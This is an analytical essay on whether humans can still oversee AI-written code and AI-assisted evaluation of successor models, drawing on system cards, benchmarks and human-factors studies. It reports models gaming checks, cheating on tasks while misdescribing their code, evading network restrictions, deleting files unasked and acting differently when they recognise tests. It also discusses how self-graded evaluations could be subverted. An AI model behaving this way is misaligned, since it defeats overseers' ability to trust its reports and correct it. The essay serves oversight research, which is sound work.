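In reply to the post, paddo praised the process but objected that every reviewer in it is Claude. If Claude tends to miss a certain kind of problem, a vote among copies of Claude may miss it too. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one programming task in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. On another task, models from every company failed.

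On paddo's projects, a model from another company reviews changes after Claude has reviewed them. Paddo's logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contained 51 such reviews that could be matched to an earlier review by Claude. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out, and another let one user read a different user's files.

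These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some of the bugs may have appeared after Claude's review, because the code had changed in the meantime. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of them.

The comparison also lacks a control. A second review by Claude might have found many of the same bugs, especially since paddo ran Claude's reviews at medium effort. In Yang and colleagues' larger test, combining three different models worked no better than running one model three times. Claude also judged whether the other models' findings were correct, and rejected about a quarter of the findings. If Claude rejected a real bug because of a blind spot, the bug would appear in the logs as a false alarm.

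Despite this criticism, paddo doesn't call for more people to read the code. Most of paddo's projects involve no other person. *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026), published four days after the Claude Code team's post but not in reply to it, goes further and tells developers to stop reading code unless it is truly critical. Bronsdon has agents produce evidence that the code works, gets a review from a second family of models, and asks an "oversight model" about exceptions and decisions that need human judgement.

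This can free a developer to concentrate on the most important decisions. But if the oversight model doesn't flag an exception, the developer may never hear about it. Skitka's students similarly missed gauge readings when their automated aid didn't raise an alarm, even though they, unlike the developer, had the gauges in front of them.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's best-known account of this way of working, Lopopolo's *Harness engineering*, describes one small team. That team and the Claude Code team both rely on AI to write nearly all their code and on quick repairs. Human review is optional on Lopopolo's team, but the Claude Code team requires human approval for some parts of the code.

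The difference may come more from what the teams build than from what the companies believe about oversight. Claude Code can run commands on its customers' computers, so a bad release could do widespread damage. We can't tell which approach lets fewer errors through, since neither account includes a count of silent defects found by independent inspection.

Pichai's figure of 75% is a share of all new code at Google. It is close to Anthropic's figure of over 80%, but the two companies may count differently. Code can count as AI-generated whether an engineer saw and accepted a line from an autocomplete tool or an agent wrote a program overnight that the engineer may never read.

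## When models help build and test their successors

AI labs also use their models to build and test new models. If Claude makes a mistake in a billing function, somebody may eventually notice that the accounts are wrong. A mistake in the code that tests a new model is harder to discover, because people use that code's output to judge the model. When the new model or a closely related one has helped write the test, grade the answers or explain the results, people need some other reason to trust the results.

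### Where the evidence depends on the model

Suppose a lab wants to know how often a new model claims that its code works when it doesn't. Engineers give the new model 100 programming tasks, and a related model reads each session and marks the false claims. Engineers could delegate five parts of this work to an existing model, and each can fail in a different way.

| Work delegated to a model | A possible error | A check that doesn't rely on the model |
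|---|---|---|
| Training code | Test tasks leak into the training data, so the new model has practised them | Search the data with a separately written program |
| Evaluation code | The script drops sessions that run out of time | Count the sessions by hand |
| Grading | The grader accepts a bad argument that also misled the new model | Have a person mark a random sample before seeing the grades |
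| Analysis of results | The summary blames a poor result on a broken tool | Read the original sessions |
| Choice of the next experiment | Every proposed test is about code, so nobody tests claims about research | List the important questions beforehand |

Dropping the sessions that run out of time is a small error that can change the result a lot. Suppose 80 sessions finish and 4 of them contain a false claim, while 20 run out of time and 10 of those contain one. The true rate is 14%, but the script reports 5% because it counts only the finished sessions. The defect is silent because the script runs and its percentages add up. Adding more graders, even from another company, wouldn't help because none of them would receive the dropped sessions.

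A poor choice of experiments is the hardest of these errors to notice. People can find a grading mistake by grading the same sessions again, but they have no results to check from an experiment that nobody thought to run.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Under time pressure, Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, and also to analyse results and fix problems. The company disclosed this in the model's February 2026 system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests.

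Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. The company added that teams with tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. But it judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

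Finding no evidence of misalignment is reassuring only if the tests would probably have detected it. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the tests expose 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the model's involvement means that the tests expose only 20%, a clean result lowers it only to 0.8%. Nearly all the confidence would then come from Anthropic's view of its training methods. That view depends on what similar tests found in earlier models, but not on the tests of Opus 4.6, so the argument isn't wholly circular.

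Anthropic also had evidence from trial use inside the company, from outside testers and from methods that examine a model's internal workings. According to METR (2026), Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, which would make the clean result more convincing if true. METR was reviewing Anthropic's separate report on the model's sabotage risk, and relied partly on its own measurements and partly on documents that Anthropic had written.

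Anthropic's reasons concern a model that might deliberately mislead people, but they don't cover ordinary mistakes. Even a model with no hidden goals can write a script that drops unfinished sessions, and a tired engineer can accept it.

In comments in the review *Claude Opus 4.6*, Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but objected that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wants independent evaluators with real authority. Without the disclosure, though, outsiders wouldn't have known there was anything to object to.

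Staff judgement mattered even more than usual when Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Lower benchmark scores would have easily ruled this out, but the model had roughly reached the threshold, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, the survey could have missed a dissenting view held by up to about one in six employees. Employees who use Claude every day may be the best people to ask, but the accuracy of their answers depends on how well they notice its failures.

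### Related models as graders and reviewers

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described how other Claude models had helped with the alignment assessment, which looks for unintended goals and behaviour. Tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand records of the new model's training and rated how concerning its behaviour was. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training each put Opus 4.8 through about 1,300 simulated situations, and a separate model scored its behaviour. Opus 4.7 also graded about 1,000 conversations on how well models followed Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

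People could not have done all of this by hand. In over a hundred hours of work on the assessment, experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. At six minutes each, reading 100,000 transcripts would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Without automated grading, the assessment would realistically have to be much smaller, and it could miss rare problems.

Anthropic tested whether Claude models favour Claude when they rate an agent's behaviour. It showed them records of an agent at work, some of which included an unacceptable action such as misleading the user, and asked them to rate the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. Sometimes it told them that the agent was Claude and sometimes that it was another company's model. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable favouritism, while Opus 4.7 rated the agent up to 0.4 points higher when told it was Claude.

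Opus 4.7 graded the constitution test, and every model in the comparison was a Claude. General leniency towards Claude would inflate all their scores without changing which did best.

The experiment tested only the effect of a label. Two models that learned from similar data may also accept the same bad argument, whoever it is attributed to. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that reasons like its grader may get favourable scores for reasons unrelated to the constitution. Its two investigator models generally agreed about Opus 4.8, but closely related models would also agree if they shared a blind spot, as AI code reviewers often do. To check for shared blind spots, human graders and other companies' models could grade a sample of the same conversations, focusing on those where all the Claude graders agreed.

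Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a nearly finished draft of the assessment. Anthropic gave the model access to many internal Slack channels and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model had to be told to avoid earlier reviews of this kind, because otherwise Claude found the one it had written for Opus 4.7 and produced nearly the same review.

The review called the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, in which a model adapts its behaviour to whatever is grading it in training. Anthropic agreed that it should ideally have better measurements of this, and published the criticism. A related model can evidently be a useful critic, but this one's task was to compare the draft with staff discussions. That method works well for finding known problems that a report has left out, but poorly for finding ones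 that nobody has discussed.

Later system cards contained less confident conclusions. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents. Events outside the formal tests had changed a conclusion that the tests alone had supported.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. For the November card on Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored evidence from the new model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by the judge's assessment, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of the simulated sessions, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.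 Without one, readers can't tell how far, or in which direction, to adjust the test results.

Decisions about thresholds also depend on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions but disputes its view that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold for automated AI research. In the Opus 4.8 card, that threshold covers systems that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI is making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Better tests wouldn't settle this disagreement, because people would still have to decide how much acceleration is dramatic.

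### Who chooses the better next step?

Models also help decide what researchers do next. *When AI builds itself* describes Anthropic's test of this judgement, which used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

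The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Neither set shows how often a model would beat a researcher in everyday work, because Anthropic chose the moments according to how well the researcher had done. The answer depends on how common each kind of moment is. If a share q of moments are like the 129 and the rest are like the 127, the model wins this often:

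0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only when q is above about 68%, so following the model every time would make sense only if researchers were going wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments. The calculation is rough because many moments fall between the two kinds and the 20% figure is for the models in general.

The judge could also see where the researcher's choice had led, but not where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had tried it. The suggestion might have led to a worse detour. Because the judge was itself Claude, it may also have favored Claude's suggestions. The 20% result shows that it didn't always do so, but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise from 51% to 64%, unless the judge preferred the way newer models write.

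### Choosing experiments

A better way to compare people's and models' research choices is to carry out both. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models eight new research problems in areas such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Each person or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip used to train AI models. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

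The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = computing the expert used / computing the model used

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

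The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices). Without such repeats, a researcher can mistake luck for improvement. If 20 methods are equally good and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, a researcher who tries each once will see the best score about 1.9 points above average. People deciding whether a successor is safer than the previous model need to recognise this mistake.

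The problems in TasteVal also had fast, clear scores, which safety research often lacks. On a version of four problems that withheld the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never attempted this harder version, so models might still compare well with them on it.

TasteVal used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to check every run for cheating, including runs by Opus 5.5 itself, and people then confirmed the cases it flagged. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions. The human check guarded against false accusations, but any cheating the auditor missed would have counted as skill.

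Models did less well in other tests. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, then had a separate program attempt all 415. Three other models judged which experiments were most valuable, and the top-ranked experiments matched their choices more often than random picks did. But Kanke couldn't show that the rankings were better than picking the experiment each model wrote down first.

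*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in the same fields later published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The comparison is strict, because an excellent idea that no human pursued would count as a miss. Even so, the evidence that models choose well is much stronger when somebody has already set the problem and defined success, as Jaffe and Sherburn did in TasteVal.

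### Overruling a better judge

Suppose a model and an engineer disagree, and the model is usually right in such cases. The engineer may still have good reason to overrule it, depending on the cost of each mistake. Let r be the chance that the model is right, A the cost of overruling it wrongly and B the cost of wrongly going along with it. Overruling has the lower expected cost if

(1 − r) × B > r × A

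If the model is right in 80% of disagreements, the engineer should overrule it whenever wrongly deferring to it would do more than four times as much harm as wrongly overruling it. For example, an engineer might want to repeat a safety test that the model has labeled unnecessary. Repeating the test would take the lab a day, while skipping it could lead the lab to release a model with a dangerous fault.

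A person can therefore overrule a model without believing that they know better. The engineer in this example only has to judge that the question is important enough to justify gathering more evidence, which is easier than finding the right answer. People may still be able to make that judgment long after models have become better researchers than they are.

The rule is hard to apply because r varies with the question. A model that is right in 80% of disagreements about crashed training runs may be right far less often about whether its successor has a subtle flaw, especially if the model has the same flaw. People learn within hours who was right about a crash but may never learn who was right about the flaw. A good record on questions with quick answers is therefore weak evidence for trusting the model on questions without them.

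Always deferring to the model is also a problem. If an engineer accepts every conclusion because the model is usually right, the engineer's approval adds no information, and a manager who sees two signatures on a safety report is getting only one opinion. But overruling the model at random makes things worse. The engineer's approval is useful only if the engineer objects more often when the model is wrong.

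### What auditors and aircraft engineers do

Other professions have long had rules for people who are too close to the work they judge. The international ethics code for accountants warns auditors of a self-review threat, the risk that they won't properly evaluate earlier work done by themselves or their firm. It also warns of a familiarity threat, the risk that a long or close relationship with a client will make them too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. The code generally requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step aside after seven years, and it bars a firm from both keeping and auditing such a company's books.

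Both threats have close counterparts in AI labs. Having Opus 4.6 debug the code that measured it resembles self-review. An engineer who has worked happily with Claude for a year may be too accepting of its work, which is a familiarity threat.

Standards for safety-critical software also require separation between developers and checkers. DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, requires somebody other than the developer to carry out certain checks. It requires this independence for 30 of the 71 objectives it sets for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and for 2 of the 26 at the lowest criticality level that has any objectives. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, which mean that checkers don't depend on the developers for their methods, instructions or budget, respectively.

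By this standard, Anthropic's process for Opus 4.6 was partly independent. A team separate from the evaluators reviewed and criticised the findings about the model's capabilities, then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the decision. But the reviewers, like the evaluators, worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

The comparison with these professions fails in several ways. Rotation works for auditors because a new partner brings different habits and has no loyalty to earlier decisions. A lab that rotates its engineers, however, still has the same model doing much of the work. If the lab replaces one Claude grader with another, the new grader may share many of the old one's habits.

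Aircraft engineers also check software against written requirements, but nobody has written a requirement for "no dangerous goals" precise enough to verify in the same way. DO-178C lets tools perform checks, but if nobody verifies a tool's output, the developer has to show that the tool is reliable. This is practical for a tool that stays the same for years but much harder for graders that a lab replaces every few months.

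Auditors worry about conflicts of interest from friendship, fees and pride, and can disclose or remove many of them. Two models may make the same mistake without any such conflict, so there is nothing to disclose. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a company's old invoices stay the same when an auditor reads them.

### What daily users notice

Familiarity with a model may make people better at overseeing it, so the strictest requirements for independent oversight could exclude the people who know the model best. An engineer who has used it for months may have a good idea of when it bluffs or takes shortcuts, while an outsider with two weeks of access may not know what to look for.

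The Opus 4.8 card offers some support. Employees and outside pilot users reported that the model was overconfident, stopped early to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes deleted files when the task didn't clearly call for it. It also had a habit of telling users to go to bed. Some of these complaints didn't match Anthropic's measurements of the same behaviour. The users may have been wrong, or they may have noticed something the measurements missed.

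Real use also provides evidence that is hard to get from tests. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 how likely sessions were to be artificial, it easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more trouble with tests that continued real sessions from inside the company. Some of these tests started from sessions in which a model had already behaved recklessly, so problems from daily work helped make the formal tests more realistic.

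But users mostly reported what they could see in a conversation. Automated monitoring of internal use found less visible problems. In one case, the model tried to pass an automated check without fixing the tests that the check had flagged. The model also tried to get around restrictions on internet access during evaluations, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. An employee who carefully read 100 responses a day would expect to wait more than 100 working days to see one such attempt.

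Dissanayake and colleagues found in an experiment with silent defects that experience with AI systems doesn't reliably make people better at finding the systems' errors. Knowledge of one model's faults can also go out of date with the next release.

A model's account of its own work can mislead even someone who studies its faults. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that gave it opportunities to cheat, a few days after publishing a post about cheating by earlier models. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. peralice skimmed the attempts that the automated grader had marked as cheating and suspected, based on the model's descriptions, that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's descriptions differed slightly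 from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

peralice calls the findings very tentative, since the research took only a couple of days. In this case, the automated grader was more reliable than the first human check, because the person had relied on what the model said about its work. Familiarity with cheating models may well have prompted the second look, but peralice found the discrepancy only by comparing the model's claims with the code.

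## Which measures restore scrutiny

Companies can try to restore scrutiny by training people, changing their tools or reorganising review. Requiring a person to approve each action is easy to introduce but mostly adds steps. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is partly why the company now uses a classifier to approve actions instead. A measure is worthwhile only if people then find more of the errors that matter. Researchers have counted errors in only a few trials, most of them outside programming.

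| Measure | What it acts on | Who took part in trials | Effect on finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiencing failures in training | Attention | Engineering students | Large, but only for the kind of failure they experienced |
| Accountability for accuracy | Attention, willingness to say no | Students, airline pilots | Mixed |
| Thinking before seeing the AI's answer | Independent evidence | Online workers | Moderate |
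| Planted errors | Attention | Airport screeners | Measures detection, with no proof that it improves |
| Attention checks | Attention | Programming students | Unknown |
| Structured plans | Ability to detect errors, independent evidence | Developers | Unknown, though they asked for more tests |

### Letting people see the automation fail

Seeing an automated system fail can make people check it more carefully than a warning that it might fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half the students and none for the rest.

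The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The first time it missed a fault, 80% of the students who had received only the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training, where a company would rather its engineers learn it.

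At the end, the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms had made students check more often when the aid gave no alarm, but not when it offered a diagnosis. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found that wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not check more often when there was no alarm. These results add to the evidence that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* underestimates how much training can help, provided the training includes each kind of failure.

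That condition is hard to meet for coding agents. An exercise in which an agent leaves out refunds may teach developers to test refunds but not to be wary of an agent that deletes files. Labs would also have to revise the exercises as new models fail in new ways. We also don't know how long the effect lasts, because Bahner and colleagues tested the students right after training. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In their experiment, though, programmers who took extra care after a failure seemed to stop after a single correct result.

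People can also check the evidence and still miss the error. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to disprove it.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

Accountability is meant to give people a reason to check the system and overrule it if necessary. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

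Professionals responded less to being held accountable. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, though conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Perhaps an experimenter can add little to the responsibility pilots already carry. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision didn't help either.

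Engineers who maintain their own code are probably more like the pilots than the students, so reminding them that they own it may achieve little. Some already know that they aren't checking. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that this was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. A team could instead ask the author of a risky change to show a colleague which test convinced them that it worked. This takes a few minutes and gives the colleague something to question, but it hasn't been tested the way simpler forms of accountability have.

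Accountability can also backfire, for example when engineers have to write a report to block a change but can approve it with one click. Asking them to explain either decision removes the incentive to approve, as does judging reviewers on accuracy rather than speed.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about it themselves before they accept an AI system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions online. Participants either committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

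The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and chose a replacement. The simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for pictures the AI got right are calculated from the other two rows, so they are approximate.

| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
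|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its answer at once and 48% of the time if cognitive forcing made them think. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on the pictures the AI got wrong than people who never saw its answer.

Cognitive forcing made no difference to accuracy over all the pictures. Accuracy rose 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seems to have fallen about 5 when it was right, though the fall may be due to chance. On these figures, cognitive forcing would increase the number of correct answers only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and coding agents are usually more reliable than that on routine work. It therefore makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than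 rejecting a right one, as with a change to payments or to a safety test.

The most promising version for developers is to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. For example, before opening a billing function the agent wrote, a developer could write down that an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 should leave a balance of zero. This expectation is independent evidence because the developer wrote it before seeing how the agent interpreted the task. A 30-second delay produces no such evidence if the developer spends it on something else. Code reviewers could similarly write their own comments before seeing an AI reviewer's, which should preserve the independent search that Tufano and colleagues' participants largely gave up.

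Both practices take time, and Buçinca and colleagues expected people to like such designs less because they require more effort. How much programmers would benefit is a guess, since choosing an ingredient from a list of about ten is far easier than working out what a program should do.

### Planting errors at airports

Airports have planted fake threats in baggage screeners' work for decades. Threat image projection superimposes an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Screeners therefore see threats more often, which should counter people's tendency to miss rare things. Those who report a threat find out immediately whether it was planted, which is faster feedback than developers usually get.

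*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system added images to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more of these images were better at catching the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had roughly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item.

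However, the scores were too optimistic, as screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they caught of the planted images. In earlier research, screeners at an international airport thought that about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, but this may be partly because screeners learned to recognise the images. Every screener in the study saw them, so there was no comparison group. The data therefore support using planted threats to measure vigilance, but they don't show how much the threats increase it.

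Planted errors are also an inefficient way to compare individuals. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.9, which is more suitable for decisions about someone's job, required between 357 and 728 images. If a developer reviews ten changes a day and 3% of them contain a planted defect, it would take over 300 working days to see 100 planted defects. Software teams would do better to pool the results to measure the review process as a whole.

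### What catching 12 of 20 planted defects would mean

Suppose a team plants 20 defects in changes awaiting review, and its reviewers catch 12. The best estimate of d, the detection rate, is

d = 12 / 20 = 60%

With so few defects, luck can change the catch rate a lot. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 39% to 78%. If the team had planted 200 defects and caught 120, the interval would be 53% to 67%.

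The team can also use d to estimate how many real defects got through. If reviewers found 30 real defects in the same changes, the total is about 30 / d:

| Detection rate | Real defects in total | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 38 | 8 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 39% | 77 | 47 |

A team can learn from an exercise of this size that its review is far from perfect, but not whether 8 or 47 defects escaped. The true uncertainty may be even greater, because the interval is calculated as if the 20 results were independent. They aren't if two reviewers handled most of the changes or if half the defects were of the same type.

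The estimate of escaped defects also assumes that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch 60% of planted defects but only 30% of real ones, the 30 real defects they found were out of 100, so 70 escaped.

There are good reasons to expect such a gap. People can plant only the faults they think of, so the test will leave out any fault the whole team overlooks. A planted defect also tends to be a single altered line in otherwise sound work, and may look out of place. If an agent gets the refund rules wrong, the same mistake may run through its plan, code, tests and summary, and a realistic planted defect would have to change all of them consistently. A model would plant defects faster, but if the reviewers also rely on that model, it may plant the faults it is good at spotting.

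A team could reuse real defects that once escaped review, but this errs in the other direction, because those defects are probably harder to find than average. The team could also have outsiders examine a few changes in great depth and compare their findings with those of the ordinary review. This would serve the same purpose as covert tests at airports, but would be too expensive to do often.

Planting defects in real work has its own risks. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted defects and make sure that none reaches customers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. Similarly, a reviewer who has found the planted defect in a change may stop looking for real ones.

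### Attention checks in a coding tool

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an hour to solve one problem using Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. As a check, Clover occasionally suggested a line that contradicted what the student was trying to do, such as subtracting one from a counter that should go up. Students who accepted the line failed the check. The researchers didn't tell them about the checks beforehand.

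Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab tended to fail more checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because students fail a check by accepting a misleading suggestion. A student who accepts nothing passes every check, even without reading the suggestions. Comparing how often each student accepts ordinary and misleading suggestions would be more informative. A student who accepts 30% of the ordinary ones and 25% of the misleading ones fails few checks but can hardly tell the two kinds apart.

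Failing checks was only weakly correlated with how well students did on the task (−0.17), possibly because students could fix a bad line later. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting did no better either. Since every student received the checks without knowing about them, the experiment couldn't test whether checks make people more careful. Testing that would require giving the checks to only some people, telling them when they fail, and counting the ordinary errors each group misses.

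Even if the check works, it would be hard to use outside a classroom because the tool deliberately puts wrong code into someone's program. Developers might reasonably object to a paid product that does this.

### Agreeing on a plan before the agent acts

Felder and colleagues designed their tool, Waypoint, to help developers review an agent's plan more thoroughly. The agent lists the assumptions behind its plan and the evidence for each, highlights unusual decisions, and ends each phase with conditions the code must meet. Developers can reject assumptions, comment on specific passages, or add conditions.

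A plan for the billing function might list the assumption that refunds don't affect the balance, and a developer could reject that assumption before the agent wrote any code. This works only if the agent identifies its assumptions. If the plan doesn't mention refunds, the developer has to notice the omission.

Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added to the software's required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. They spent less effort on how the plan was presented. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode, including the time the agent needed for revisions. Carrying out the plans cost an average of $4.15, compared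 with $3.29.

It is unclear whether this improved the code. Agents carried out all 32 plans and also attempted the tasks 16 times without a plan, and every version passed the researchers' tests of the requested features. Because even the code written without a plan passed, the tests can't show which kind of review is better. One agent following an ordinary plan passed even though it left out all the planned web and mobile changes.

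The agents kept 31 of the 33 assessable commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in ordinary plans. The commitments differed between the two kinds of plan, so some of the gap may come from Waypoint users asking for things that were easier to deliver. But most of the broken commitments in ordinary plans concerned tests and other checks, and Waypoint requires a record of those.

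Developers trusted Waypoint more (3.81 out of 5, against 3.25) and were more willing to let the agent proceed without further changes. Fifteen of the 16 thought it helped them understand what the agent would do, yet they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the plan and the codebase. The quiz had only three questions and may have missed a real improvement. If it didn't, the tool increased people's confidence without increasing their understanding, which is bad for oversight. Felder and colleagues cite research by He, Demartini and Gadiraju in which plausible plans led people to trust an agent too much. Planting a false assumption in both kinds of plan would show which kind helps developers catch it.

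### Choosing what people read and who reads it

Organisational measures are harder to test because they change how a whole team works. The case for them rests mostly on reasoning and on findings from other fields.

Reserving human attention for high-risk changes, as Anthropic does with its risk tiers, is the easiest measure to justify. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain an error, people have time to read 100, and they find half of the errors in what they read. If they choose at random, they will catch two or three. If a classifier directs them to 100 changes that contain 30 of the errors, they will catch 15. The work may also hold their attention better, because 30% of the changes they read will contain an error instead of 5%.

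The other 20 errors are in changes that the classifier labeled safe, and nobody reads those. If the classifier is related to the model that wrote the code, both may miss the same problem. Teams therefore also need to audit a random sample of low-risk changes, because otherwise they won't know how well the classifier works.

Regular work without AI is meant to preserve engineers' ability to detect errors. Half a day every two weeks would take up 5% of an engineer's time, and the engineer would also lose any gains from using an agent during those hours. What engineers practise matters more than how long they practise. Casner and colleagues found that the airline pilots they tested had more trouble keeping track of the flight than flying by hand, so engineers should probably spend the time diagnosing unfamiliar faults in their own systems rather than typing routine code. Companies may also meet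 resistance. Some developers turned down METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI.

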